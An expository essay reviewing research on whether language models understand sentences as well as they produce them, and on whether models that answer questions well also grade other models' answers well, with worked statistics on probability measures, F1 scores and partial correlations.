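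The adult patients are weaker evidence that people can learn to speak without understanding. They learned their language normally, decades before they became ill, and the speech they still have may depend on what they once understood. Their cases show that adults can continue to speak fluently after largely losing comprehension, but they don't show whether children can learn to speak before they understand.

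The human order is thus a strong regularity for early words, but it doesn't hold for all of language. A model that wrote grammatical sentences before it could reliably interpret them would differ from a one-year-old learning the word "shoe", but it would have something in common with a three-year-old describing a car and a cow. The order alone would therefore not show that the model thinks in an unfamiliar way.

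## What counts as comprehension in a language model

Whether a three-year-old seems to understand a sentence depends partly on whether researchers ask her to act it out, point to a picture or just look at one. The choice of test matters at least as much for a language model, which can pass one test and fail another on the same sentence. The claim that models write better than they understand is therefore hard to assess without knowing how researchers measured understanding.

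### Three tests of one pair of sentences

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses the minimal pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" as an example. A researcher could test a model on this pair in at least three ways.

| Measure | What the researcher does | What the model needs in order to pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
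| Probability | Compares the probabilities the model gives the two sentences | A preference for "has" after "every child" |
| Content question | Shows one sentence and asks, "Did any child not study?" | The meaning of the sentence and of the question |
| Verdict | Asks which is the better English sentence | The preference for "has", an idea of what "better" means here, and an answer in the right form |

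The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Researchers usually add logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking:

$$\log P(\text{sentence}) = \sum_i \log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

Both sentences begin with "Every child", so the difference comes from "has" or "have" and the tokens that follow. The model doesn't have to answer a question or generate anything.

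If comprehension means getting the meaning, only the content question tests it directly. Both sentences mean that all the children studied, so a model that understands them should answer "no" for both, whether or not it notices the bad grammar. Many people who can follow conversations in a foreign language would miss the wrong verb. A model could also prefer "has" because of which words tend to follow which, without knowing what studying is.

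Researchers disagree about what a model's sentence probabilities measure. Bunzeck and Zarrieß counted minimal pairs as a test of comprehension. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, suggests that probabilities test production, because they measure how readily a model would generate a sentence, and that prompts test comprehension, because the model reads the sentence as part of the prompt. A model that does well on probabilities but poorly on prompts would therefore understand better than it produces on Bunzeck and Zarrieß's reading, but the reverse on Pasternak's.

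Probabilities also reflect more than grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a sentence's probability as depending on how likely people are to express its message and on whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. GPT-2, an early model, gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences therefore tests grammar only if the sentences have nearly the same message.

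Some critics count the need to compare sentences in pairs against the models, since people can judge a sentence on its own. They argue that if probability reflected grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues reply that we should not expect a cut-off even from a model with perfect grammar, because a grammatical sentence with a rare message can be less probable than an ungrammatical one with a common message. They tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found that probability separated the two kinds of sentence poorly, as the account predicts.

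### When asking gives a worse result

Hu and Levy compared probabilities with answers to prompts in six models (three versions of Flan-T5 and three of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5). The easiest task was to predict the last word of a text, such as "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large". The models also chose the more plausible of two endings, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the", judged single sentences, and compared the two sentences of a minimal pair. The last two tasks used 735 pairs. Hu and Levy phrased the prompt for each task in three ways.

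Hu and Levy tested language models both by measuring the probabilities they assign to text and by prompting them with questions about language. The probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The two methods also agreed less as the task moved further from predicting the next word, with a correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the last word of a text but only about 0.2 for judgments of sentences. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer such a prompt correctly doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge being tested.

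The comparison was somewhat unfair to prompting when the model judged single sentences. The probability method always compared two sentences, while the prompt showed only one, and the model had to favour "Yes" for a good sentence and "No" for a bad one. A model that leaned towards "Yes" could get every bad sentence wrong even if it always gave "Yes" a higher probability for the good sentence than for the bad one. When the prompt showed both sentences, accuracy rose for every model that had been doing better than chance, but the probability method was still generally more accurate.

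Chinese was an exception. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of Chinese sentences correctly about 80% of the time when asked in a prompt, and about 60% of the time when judged by the probabilities it gave the sentences. Hu and Levy suggest that a model developed mainly for English may give a Chinese sentence sensible probabilities only when other Chinese text comes before it, as it does in a prompt.

Asking a language model a question can fail to reveal what it knows. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model that has never seen the word "grammatical". It could know as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) also treats stating whether a sentence is grammatical as a separate ability from distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and looks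 for evidence of the second ability in a model's internal activity rather than in its answers.

Linguists make a similar distinction in people between competence, what a speaker knows about her language, and performance, what she does with it on a particular occasion. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities could count as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction doesn't apply to models. A person who misreads a complicated sentence may get it right with more time, but extra time doesn't change a model's probabilities. This objection is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the reasoning becomes part of the text they use to predict the answer.

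In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether demanding tasks hurt weaker models most, as they do younger children. They used 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For grammar and word prediction, they compared asking the model a question with reading its probabilities directly. For number puzzles and trick questions, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose one, counting the answer to which it gave the higher probability as its choice.

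The advantage of the easier test shrank as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for everything except the trick questions, though only barely for grammar (p = 0.046). One trick question says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but larger models strongly preferred tempting wrong answers such as $3. The trend also didn't hold within every model family. Pythia and OLMo models did little better than guessing when asked about grammar, whatever their size.

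The choice of test also affects when an ability seems to appear. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B at ten points in its training. Its direct predictions of the last word soon stopped improving, while its answers to the question "What word is most likely to come next?" kept improving for much longer. A researcher who relied on the question would think the ability appeared later, and might wrongly conclude that the model learned to write before it learned to understand.

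None of these 13 models had been further trained as assistants. They had learned to continue text, not to answer questions, so some of their trouble with prompts may not apply to chatbots.

### Newer and larger models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, many of them trained as assistants. On 1,048 minimal pairs, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when scored by the probabilities they assigned to the sentences than when asked about them, while larger models did better when asked.

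The two methods still often gave different results for particular pairs. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of around 0.25, on a scale where 0 means that two methods agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 means that they always agree. If each method is right about 90 of 100 pairs, for example, a kappa of 0.25 means that both are wrong about the same three or so, so in about seven of the ten cases where the model gives the wrong verdict, its probabilities favour the right sentence.

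Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's judgments about sentences are based on its own probabilities. If they are, the judgments should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of an almost identical model, such as one that differs only in the random starting point of its training. They found no such difference and concluded that models use different knowledge to judge sentences than to generate them.

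That conclusion may be too strong, because two unreliable tests of the same knowledge will also agree poorly. The laboratory tests of infants' comprehension that Bates described agreed poorly, and nobody concludes from this that infants have several kinds of comprehension. But the result is still evidence against treating a model's verdict as a report of what it would write.

Pasternak's experiments are more recent and come closer to testing meaning. They concern stress, which he marked with capital letters, bold type and similar devices. Suppose Mary's only gifts were two books, one for her teacher and one for a friend. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is then true, and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Both sentences are grammatical, so a model can't choose between them by grammar alone. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs broadly like this, each with a context that made one sentence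 better, and tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families.

All 17 models did better than chance when scored by the probabilities they assigned to the two sentences. The small models did worse when prompted for an answer, as in earlier studies. But the three highest scores came from prompts that asked the model to choose between the two sentences, with Gemma 4 31B reaching 95.3%. Pasternak attributes this to the fact that models rarely write a word in capitals without a reason, which makes both sentences improbable and the difference between their probabilities less informative. When both sentences are in the prompt, it doesn't matter how unlikely the model would be to write them.

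To test this, he replaced the capitals and bold type with random symbols around the stressed word, which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell less for choosing than for probabilities, and the number of cases in which choosing was significantly better rose from 5 to 12 out of 34. Asking about one sentence at a time worked poorly throughout, and with the random symbols it was hardly better than guessing.

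Pasternak's results suggest that probabilities can also fail to show what a model knows when the test sentences are unlike what it normally writes. The same may be true for languages with little training text. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that giving instructions in the language being tested improved accuracy most for those languages, which is similar to Hu and Levy's result for Chinese.

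*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models scored higher when prompted than when judged by their probabilities in nearly all its tests of inferences like the one from "some" to "not all". In several cases, the correlation between the two methods was close to zero or negative. But the study measures accuracy as the share of "true" responses, so a model that tends to answer "true" would score well without making the inference.

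A model may also favour whichever option comes first. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) points out that the model's accuracy would then reflect that preference rather than its knowledge of grammar. Researchers can control for this by presenting each pair in both orders, as Song and colleagues and Pasternak did. A model that always picks the first sentence then scores exactly 50%.

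### Who "he" is

Comparing probabilities isn't always possible. When people continue a story that begins "John infuriated Bill", they tend to write about John next, since he caused the anger. After "John praised Bill", they tend to write about Bill, who presumably did something to deserve the praise. With either kind of verb, people write about John more often if the continuation has to start with "He". The token "he" is the same whether it refers to John or Bill, so the probability a model gives it doesn't show which man is meant.

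People have a good reason to treat the two tasks differently. Speakers are more likely to use a pronoun for the subject of the previous sentence, so "he" is itself a clue that John is meant. With invented numbers, suppose that after "John praised Bill" speakers go on to mention John 20% of the time and Bill 80%, and that they use "he" for 80% of their mentions of John but only 40% of their mentions of Bill. The probability that "he" means John is then

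$$P(\text{John} \mid \text{he}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.33$$

A listener who hears "he" should raise the probability that it refers to John from 20% to 33%. Someone whose production and interpretation differ in this way is doing both tasks sensibly, so the difference doesn't show that they are better at one than the other.

In *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the same adjustment. They built 541 items for each task from 271 verbs and gave them to four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. One prompt asked the model to choose between the subject and the object, and another asked it to continue the story. A third asked, depending on the task, whether the next sentence would begin with the subject or whether the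 pronoun referred to the subject. For the fourth method, they asked the same question as in the third but measured the probability of "Yes".

The human difference appeared in only 6 of the 16 combinations of 4 models and 4 prompts. The two Llama models showed it with both versions of the yes/no question, and GPT-4o showed it with one version of that question and when continuing the story. Qwen never showed it. The smaller Llama model sometimes reversed the effect of the verb, choosing the subject less often after verbs like "infuriate" than after verbs like "praise".

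Llama 3.3 70B with the yes/no question matched people most closely. The table gives differences, in percentage points, in how often people and the model chose the subject ("John"). The human figures come from an earlier study.

| Difference | People | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of "he" after verbs like "infuriate" | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| Effect of "he" after verbs like "praise" | 35.2 | 31.0 |
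| Effect of the verb without "he" | 47.2 | 19.4 |
| Effect of the verb with "he" | 28.8 | 9.2 |

The model responded to the pronoun about as strongly as people did, but much less strongly to the verb. Lam and colleagues regard the pronoun match as an isolated case.

The yes/no question is also a strange test of production, since the model only predicts how a continuation would begin and doesn't write one. The prompt to continue the story matches the task people did, but it gave the least human-like results overall. This may be partly because the researchers had the models always pick the most probable token. If a model slightly preferred Bill after every sentence with "praised", it would write about Bill every time, while a group of people with the same slight preference would give mixed answers. The results therefore don't establish whether models interpret pronouns as people do, but they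 show that testing with one prompt isn't enough to find out.

### One network in two roles

Some researchers doubt that the human distinction between comprehension and production applies to models. In *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) point out that the two abilities follow separate paths in children, though each helps the other develop. Both also depend on things outside language, such as attention and physical growth. A model's development involves fewer interacting processes. They compare using a model's output to learn about human language with studying a Cessna, a small aeroplane, to learn how birds fly, because models and people, like aeroplanes and birds, do something similar in different ways.

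Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, derive a more specific challenge from this work. A model uses the same mechanism to read text and to write it, which would seem to rule out any meaningful difference between the two. Most current models do use the same mechanism for both. While such a model reads a prompt, it calculates probabilities for the next token at every position, as it does when writing, but the software doesn't use them to pick tokens until the prompt ends.

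The argument is a good reason not to explain a model's gap the way we explain a child's, since a model has no separate speech system that could mature late. But one mechanism can still be better at one task than at another. Someone who can multiply can work out 53 × 61 in a minute or two, but will probably take longer to find which two numbers multiply to give 3,233, although this too requires only multiplication. Cannizzaro and Hendriks similarly used a single ranking of constraints to explain why children can say a sentence correctly but misunderstand the same sentence.

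*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) argues that recognising a string can take much more computation than generating one, even when both tasks use the same formal grammar, the set of rules that defines which strings belong to a language. A program can generate a string by applying the rules in any way the grammar allows, but to recognise one it has to find out whether the rules could have produced that particular string, and how. Peyrichou adds that generation can become as hard as recognition, or harder, when the string has to meet strict requirements. GPT-4 had similar trouble generating sentences when West and colleagues gave it strict rules to follow.

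Marklová and colleagues tested the argument by having Llama 3.1 8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals and recording the probability of each token. They then fed the same poems back to the model after different prompts and recorded the probabilities again. Some of the new prompts also asked for a poem, but with different wording. Others presented the poem as something to rate or comment on, such as "Here is a poem about a rabbit, please rate the poem." The model never gave a rating, because the researchers only wanted to know how the prompt affected the probabilities of the poem's tokens.

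If only the mechanism mattered, a request to rate the poem should have changed the probabilities about as much as a reworded request to write one. It changed them 1.8 times as much. The rating prompts changed a token's probability by about 3.5 percentage points on average. In four other models, the ratio ranged from 1.53 to 2.11. The effect was largest at the start of a poem and shrank as the poem went on, presumably because the earlier lines became a better guide to the next word than the prompt.

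The ratio depends on how much the writing prompts differ. The first experiment compared two nearly identical requests for a poem and gave a ratio of about 3.5. The ratio fell to 1.8 when the researchers added other requests, such as one from a parent whose child wants to hear a poem. Adding more unusual requests might reduce it further. The researchers did not compare one rating prompt with another, which would have shown whether the probabilities depend on the model's role or only on how much the prompts differ.

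A shift in probability is neither right nor wrong, so even a large one would not measure comprehension. "Here is a poem" might suggest a poem by a published author, while "Please write a poem" suggests one by a chatbot, and different authors use different words. A simple program that counted which words follow which prompts would also show a shift, without understanding any of the poems. The shifts were also small, with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 between the original probabilities and those under a rating prompt. Marklová and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how meaningful such a difference is.

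Their experiment therefore shows that models are sensitive to how a prompt presents a text. It refutes the idea that a shared mechanism must treat a text the same way whatever the model's role, but it can't show whether a model understands poems better or worse than it writes them.

### What a wrong verdict is worth

Some researchers regard models' wrong judgments about grammar as real failures. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* argues that models can't serve as theories of human language unless their linguistic behaviour is on a par with humans'. The models tested there could not identify grammatical errors consistently, despite vast amounts of training text and human feedback on their answers. Giving people and models the same test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the same test can make different demands on different people. That is why researchers don't ask one-year-olds whether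 a sentence is acceptable. An adult's wrong answer is more informative because we can usually assume that the adult understood the question.

A wrong verdict is stronger evidence that a model failed to understand a sentence when the model rarely gives wrong verdicts on sentences it does understand. Suppose a model understands 80 of 100 sentences but gives the wrong verdict on 24 of those 80 because it handles the question badly. It guesses on the other 20 and gets 10 wrong. Only 10 of its 34 wrong verdicts, or 29%, come from a failure to understand. Suppose a second model also understands 80 sentences but handles the question better, giving the wrong verdict on only 2 of them. If it also gets 10 of the other 20 wrong by guessing, 10 of its 12 wrong verdicts, or 83%, come from a failure to understand.

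A wrong verdict from a small model is therefore weak evidence that it failed to understand. It is stronger evidence for the largest models, which did better in Song and colleagues' tests when they were asked directly than when they were assessed by probability. Even then, the wording of the question or the order of the options may have caused a single wrong verdict.

The reason for a wrong verdict matters much less to someone who uses a judge model. If the model marks a student's correct answer as wrong, the student loses the mark even if the model's probabilities favoured the correct answer. Users often can't check those probabilities. For example, two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users get the probability of any token they chose from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

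Access to the probabilities would not solve the problem either. Comparing probabilities works well for "has" and "have" because the two sentences differ in only one word and mean the same thing. Two answers to a question about tax law usually differ in much more, and a common mistake may well be more probable than the correct answer. To find out which answer the model rates as correct, the user has to ask it to judge them.

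## Whether skill at answering predicts skill at judging

People often choose a judge model in the simplest way, by taking the one that answers questions best, as Lin, Wei and colleagues note in *Do Before You Judge* (2025). This works only if models that answer well also judge well. That assumption seems reasonable, since nobody would ask a person who can't do algebra to mark an algebra exam, but researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about it.

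### Judging trivia answers

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared models' skill at answering and judging the same questions in an early study, *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*. They had four models answer 905 trivia questions, such as which element has the chemical symbol Cs, and marked the answers by hand. Three of the models then judged the answers without seeing an answer key. The fourth, a weaker model called Vicuna-13b, only answered.

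The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly and the percentage of its verdicts that matched the human marks. The bottom row is for an imaginary judge that approves everything, so its score is the percentage of the judged answers that humans marked right.

| Judge | Own answers | Judging GPT-3.5 | Judging GPT-4 | Judging PaLM-2 | Judging Vicuna-13b | Average for judging |
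| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 79 | – | 78 | 77 | 33 | 62 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 88 | – | 87 | 64 | 80 |
| PaLM-2 | 66 | 79 | 79 | – | 52 | 70 |
| Approves everything | – | 79 | 88 | 66 | 46 | – |

Oh and colleagues conclude that models judge answers less well than they answer questions. This was true of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but PaLM-2 was slightly better at judging. These comparisons mean little, though, because a judge's score depends so much on whose answers it judges. GPT-3.5 judged about 78% of GPT-4's answers correctly, but it would have scored about 88% by approving all of them. PaLM-2's average of 70% was no better than the 71% it would have scored by approving everything. Only GPT-4 clearly beat that baseline on every set of answers, by 9 to 21 points.

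GPT-3.5's score of 33% on Vicuna's answers is strange, since it could have done better by approving or rejecting all of them. Vicuna often added new questions or lists of options to its answers, and Oh and colleagues found that the judges marked such replies inconsistently. The score may therefore reflect how GPT-3.5 handled these additions more than what it knew about trivia.

### Catching mistakes

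A more revealing analysis covers only the questions that the judge had also answered correctly. If it applied the same knowledge when judging, it should have made almost no mistakes.

| Judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers caught | All verdicts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,361 of 1,589 (86%) | 102 of 323 (32%) | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 1,302 of 1,658 (79%) | 460 of 578 (80%) | 79% |
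| PaLM-2 | 1,450 of 1,600 (91%) | 51 of 313 (16%) | 78% |

GPT-4 caught five times as large a share of the wrong answers as PaLM-2, although all three judges look equally good in the last column. PaLM-2 approved 91% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones, so its verdict hardly depended on whether the answer was right. GPT-4 had the opposite weakness, rejecting 356 right answers.

The PaLM-2 row contains over 100 more answers than the three other models could have given to the questions PaLM-2 solved, so the table either includes some of PaLM-2's own answers or has a mistake. Even if all the extra answers were wrong ones that PaLM-2 approved, it would have rejected only about a quarter of the remaining wrong answers.

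Oh and colleagues summarise these results with the F1 score, which is common in studies of judge models. If $TP$ is the number of right answers the judge approves, $FP$ the number of wrong answers it approves and $FN$ the number of right answers it rejects, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The formula does not directly reward rejecting a wrong answer. PaLM-2 therefore comes first with 0.88, followed by GPT-3.5 with 0.86 and GPT-4 with 0.85, the reverse of their order at catching mistakes. A judge that approved everything would have scored higher than all three on the answers they judged, though only slightly higher than GPT-4.

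This matters for oversight, where people use a judge to find mistakes before anyone acts on them. Suppose a company has 1,000 answers to check, 50 of them wrong, and the judges perform as they did on the trivia questions.

| | PaLM-2 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 50 | 8 | 40 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 950 | 89 | 204 |
| All verdicts that are right | 87% | 79% |

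A company that chose the judge with more right verdicts would let 42 mistakes through instead of 10. With GPT-4, though, someone would have to recheck 204 good answers. Approving every answer would score even higher on the measure in the last row, at 95%, but would catch no mistakes. As models improve and make fewer mistakes, overall agreement will become a worse measure of whether a judge can find the ones that remain.

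A judge can approve a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly. One likely reason is that Oh and colleagues told the judges to reply with only a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect". A judge that replies immediately may never produce its own answer to compare with the one it is judging.

Oh and colleagues were also troubled by the opposite case, in which a judge answered a question wrongly but approved another model's right answer. GPT-4 approved 35 of 45 such answers, and PaLM-2 approved 296 of 332. They suggest that such judges aren't grading according to what they know. But a judge might recognise a right answer it couldn't produce, just as people often recognise a name they couldn't recall. PaLM-2's general tendency to approve answers is enough to explain its result. Recognition is more plausible for GPT-4, which approved few wrong answers elsewhere, although 45 answers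 is a small sample.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, found that models with similar skill at solving school maths problems can differ greatly at grading them. They collected 2,999 solutions by a small model, of which 52% were wrong. A judge had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, find the first wrong step and explain the mistake. Zeng and colleagues combined the results into one score:

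$$\text{MR-Score} = w_1 \max(0, \text{MCC}) + w_2\, A_{\text{step}} + w_3\, A_{\text{reason}}$$

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how well the judge's verdicts match the correct ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. $A_{\text{step}}$ is the share of wrong solutions in which the judge found the first wrong step, and $A_{\text{reason}}$ is the share in which it also explained the mistake correctly. The published scores fit weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on these three measures, in that order.

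Claude 3 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V2 solved the problems almost as well as GPT-4, but as graders they scored 23.5 and 29.8 out of 100, compared with 50.5 for GPT-4 Turbo.

The design of the test probably widened this gap. Zeng and colleagues chose the weights to separate the models as much as possible. The problems had also become too easy to distinguish between strong solvers, since the best models already solved more than 80% of them. A harder test of solving might have shown that Claude 3 Sonnet was worse at math than GPT-4.

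Some specialised maths models scored even lower, near zero. WizardMath, for example, approved 99.3% of the right solutions and rejected 0.5% of the wrong ones. Zeng and colleagues think such models had adapted so closely to the format of the original problems that they couldn't follow the grading instructions. If so, their scores are weak evidence of whether they could recognise a mistake.

The verdicts alone show how much a judge's tendencies depend on the prompt. Zeng and colleagues tested each model with and without three worked examples of grading.

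| Judge | Right solutions approved, no examples | Wrong solutions rejected, no examples | Right solutions approved, three examples | Wrong solutions rejected, three examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70% | 92% | 83% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35% | 90% | 88% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 94% | 60% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 98% | 41% | 80% |

Without examples, these judges rejected far too many solutions, whereas GPT-3.5 had approved most of the wrong trivia answers. Perhaps asking for the first wrong step implies that there is one. With examples, Claude 3 Sonnet went from rejecting most of the right solutions to approving most of the wrong ones. A model's tendency to approve or reject therefore depends on the prompt, and a judge that catches 90% of mistakes with one prompt may catch half as many with another.

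Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) reached a conclusion in *JudgeBench* that seems to contradict Zeng's. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding several times each. From the questions it answered correctly on only some attempts, they made 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. They asked a judge to pick the right answer in each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong.

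They then had four of the judges answer the questions themselves. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Model | All questions: answering | All questions: judging | Coding: answering | Coding: judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 57 | 74 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65 | 64 | 88 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58 | 57 | 67 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 | 47 | 64 | 26 |

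Tan and colleagues describe the two abilities as highly correlated. The correlation across these four models is about 0.99, but four is a very small sample. The results also vary widely by subject, which the overall averages don't show. In coding, every model was 14 to 38 points better at writing a correct program than at picking one out, while in maths every model was better at judging.

GPT-4o's scores of 55% and 57% don't show that it was equally good at both tasks, because the chance of guessing correctly differed between them. Many of the questions had up to ten options, so a guessed answer would rarely be right. A judge that guessed would have to be right twice in a row, which happens 25% of the time. Tan and colleagues compare their judges with a guessing rate of 50%, which makes some of them look worse than they were.

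They also prompted the judge to write its own answer before comparing the other two. Because the judge had to answer first, it is less surprising that models good at answering are also good at judging.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Tan and colleagues compared models whose answering scores ranged from 40% to 65%, while Zeng and colleagues emphasised differences among models that solved nearly equally well. Judging may improve with answering over a wide range of ability and still vary a lot among models at about the same level. Someone choosing a model as a judge could then rely on answering scores to decide between a strong model and a weak one, but not between two similarly strong models.

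Both studies compare averages, however, and an average can't show whether a judge does better on the particular questions it can answer.

### Comparing question by question

Lin and colleagues looked at individual questions, using 11 judge models and 21 tasks, including school maths, university-level exam questions and comparisons of chatbot replies. Each judge answered the questions and then judged three weaker models' answers one at a time. On average, models that answered better usually judged better, as Tan and colleagues had found.

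Each judge also seemed to do much better on questions it could answer. On the MMLU-Pro exam questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 0.89 when judging questions it had answered correctly and 0.33 when judging the others. This looks like strong evidence that judging depends on knowing the answer.

But a judge that approved everything could have had the same scores. The questions a judge can answer tend to be the easier ones, so other models are more often right about them too. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, approving all of them gives

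$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

If the other models were right 80% of the time when the judge had answered correctly and 20% of the time when it hadn't, a judge that never read the answers would score 0.89 and 0.33, the same scores as Llama.

The real judges read the answers but approved too many. Lin and colleagues averaged results over maths problems, exam questions and a writing task, and found that the share of answers each judge approved was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. The excess was small for maths, where most answers were right anyway, and largest for writing.

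To remove the effect of easy questions, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. For each question, let $G$ be 1 if the judge answered correctly, $J$ be 1 if its verdict was right and $A$ be 1 if the answer it judged was right. Each is otherwise 0. Writing $r$ for the ordinary correlation between two of these, the partial correlation is

$$r_{GJ \mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\, r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}$$

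The numerator is the correlation between answering and judging, minus the part we would expect merely because both are related to whether the other model was right. Dividing by the denominator rescales the result to between −1 and 1.

Eleven judges and three main sets of questions gave 33 partial correlations, of which 25 were below 0.3 and eight were between 0.3 and 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

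This claim is too strong, because a partial correlation can be weak even when the effect on the mistakes a judge catches is large. For example, a hypothetical judge might grade equal numbers of answers from each of four groups.

| | Verdicts right when the judge can answer | Verdicts right when it can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 20% |

The partial correlation for this judge is weak, at 0.28, yet the judge catches three times as many mistakes on questions it can answer as on questions it can't. The correlation is low because the judge approves nearly every right answer, whether or not it can answer the question itself, so the half of the data made up of right answers can't show any benefit from that ability. People who use a judge to find mistakes care mainly about how it handles wrong answers.

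The maths results need particular caution because several judges answered nearly all of the school problems correctly, leaving very few failures to compare with their successes. One model answered every question in a related set correctly, so there was no variation to correlate, yet its partial correlation is reported as exactly zero.

### Letting the judge use its own answer

The judges in the trivia study had to reply at once, whereas the standard prompt in this study told judges to solve the question step by step before giving a verdict. They still missed many wrong answers to exam questions that they had answered correctly on another occasion. Their F1 scores on these questions ranged from 0.46 to 0.75, which would correspond to catching about 30% to 60% of the mistakes.

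Lin and colleagues then included the judge's own earlier answer in the prompt as a reference. The F1 scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.97, equivalent to catching about 64% to 94% of the mistakes. The partial correlation between answering and judging rose by 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 correlations were now above 0.5.

This improvement is a little surprising, since the judge was already solving the question before judging. Perhaps a judge that has just read a plausible solution tends to follow it when writing its own. An answer the judge wrote in a separate conversation can't be influenced this way, because the judge hadn't yet seen the other model's work.

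Part of the rise in correlation was inevitable. If a judge approves an answer only when it matches the reference, which is the judge's own answer, then whenever the other model is right, the judge's verdict is right exactly when its own answer is. Its judging now depends heavily on its answering, but it can also make a new error, rejecting a right answer because its own was wrong. Lin and colleagues found that verdicts got worse on questions the judge had answered wrongly. On the exam questions, adding the reference improved the overall F1 score only for judges that had answered more than half of the questions correctly.

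A higher correlation therefore makes a model's answering score a better predictor of how well it judges, but doesn't by itself make the model a better judge. The method is most useful for a model that already knows the subject well.

The average increase of 0.35 also combines different tasks. The increase was about 0.3 for both the exam questions and the maths problems, and about 0.5 for the writing task. In the writing task, "answering" was already a kind of judging, because it meant choosing the better of two chatbot replies. "Judging" meant deciding whether another model had chosen correctly, so a judge shown its own earlier choice only had to check whether the other model had picked the same reply.

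### Newer judges

Judge models have improved a great deal since these studies began. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that the downloadable model Qwen2.5-32B scored 55.6 on the maths grading test on which GPT-4 Turbo had scored 50.5. On JudgeBench, o3-mini, which writes out long reasoning before it replies, picked the right answer 81% of the time at its highest setting, compared with 57% for GPT-4o. It was right about all 42 coding pairs, so the trouble earlier models had judging programs was not permanent.

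Training a model specifically to judge can also help. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 41% on JudgeBench when they asked it to judge, while a model of the same family and size that another team had trained to score answers reached 62%. Some of this difference comes from the test, because the trained model scored each answer separately. It therefore couldn't contradict itself when the order was reversed, and guessing would have earned it 50% instead of 25%. But the result suggests that developers can improve a model's judging without first making it much better at answering.

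Judges do well when they have to recognise something rather than solve a problem. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) started with 37 models and eight tasks, most of which involved spotting undesirable replies, such as instructions for phishing or remarks that could harm a brand. Given a suitable prompt, GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters agreed closely with the human labels. Roughly half of the labels were positive, so these judges could not have done well by giving the same verdict every time. However, one person supplied all the labels, so it is unknown how often a second person would have disagreed.

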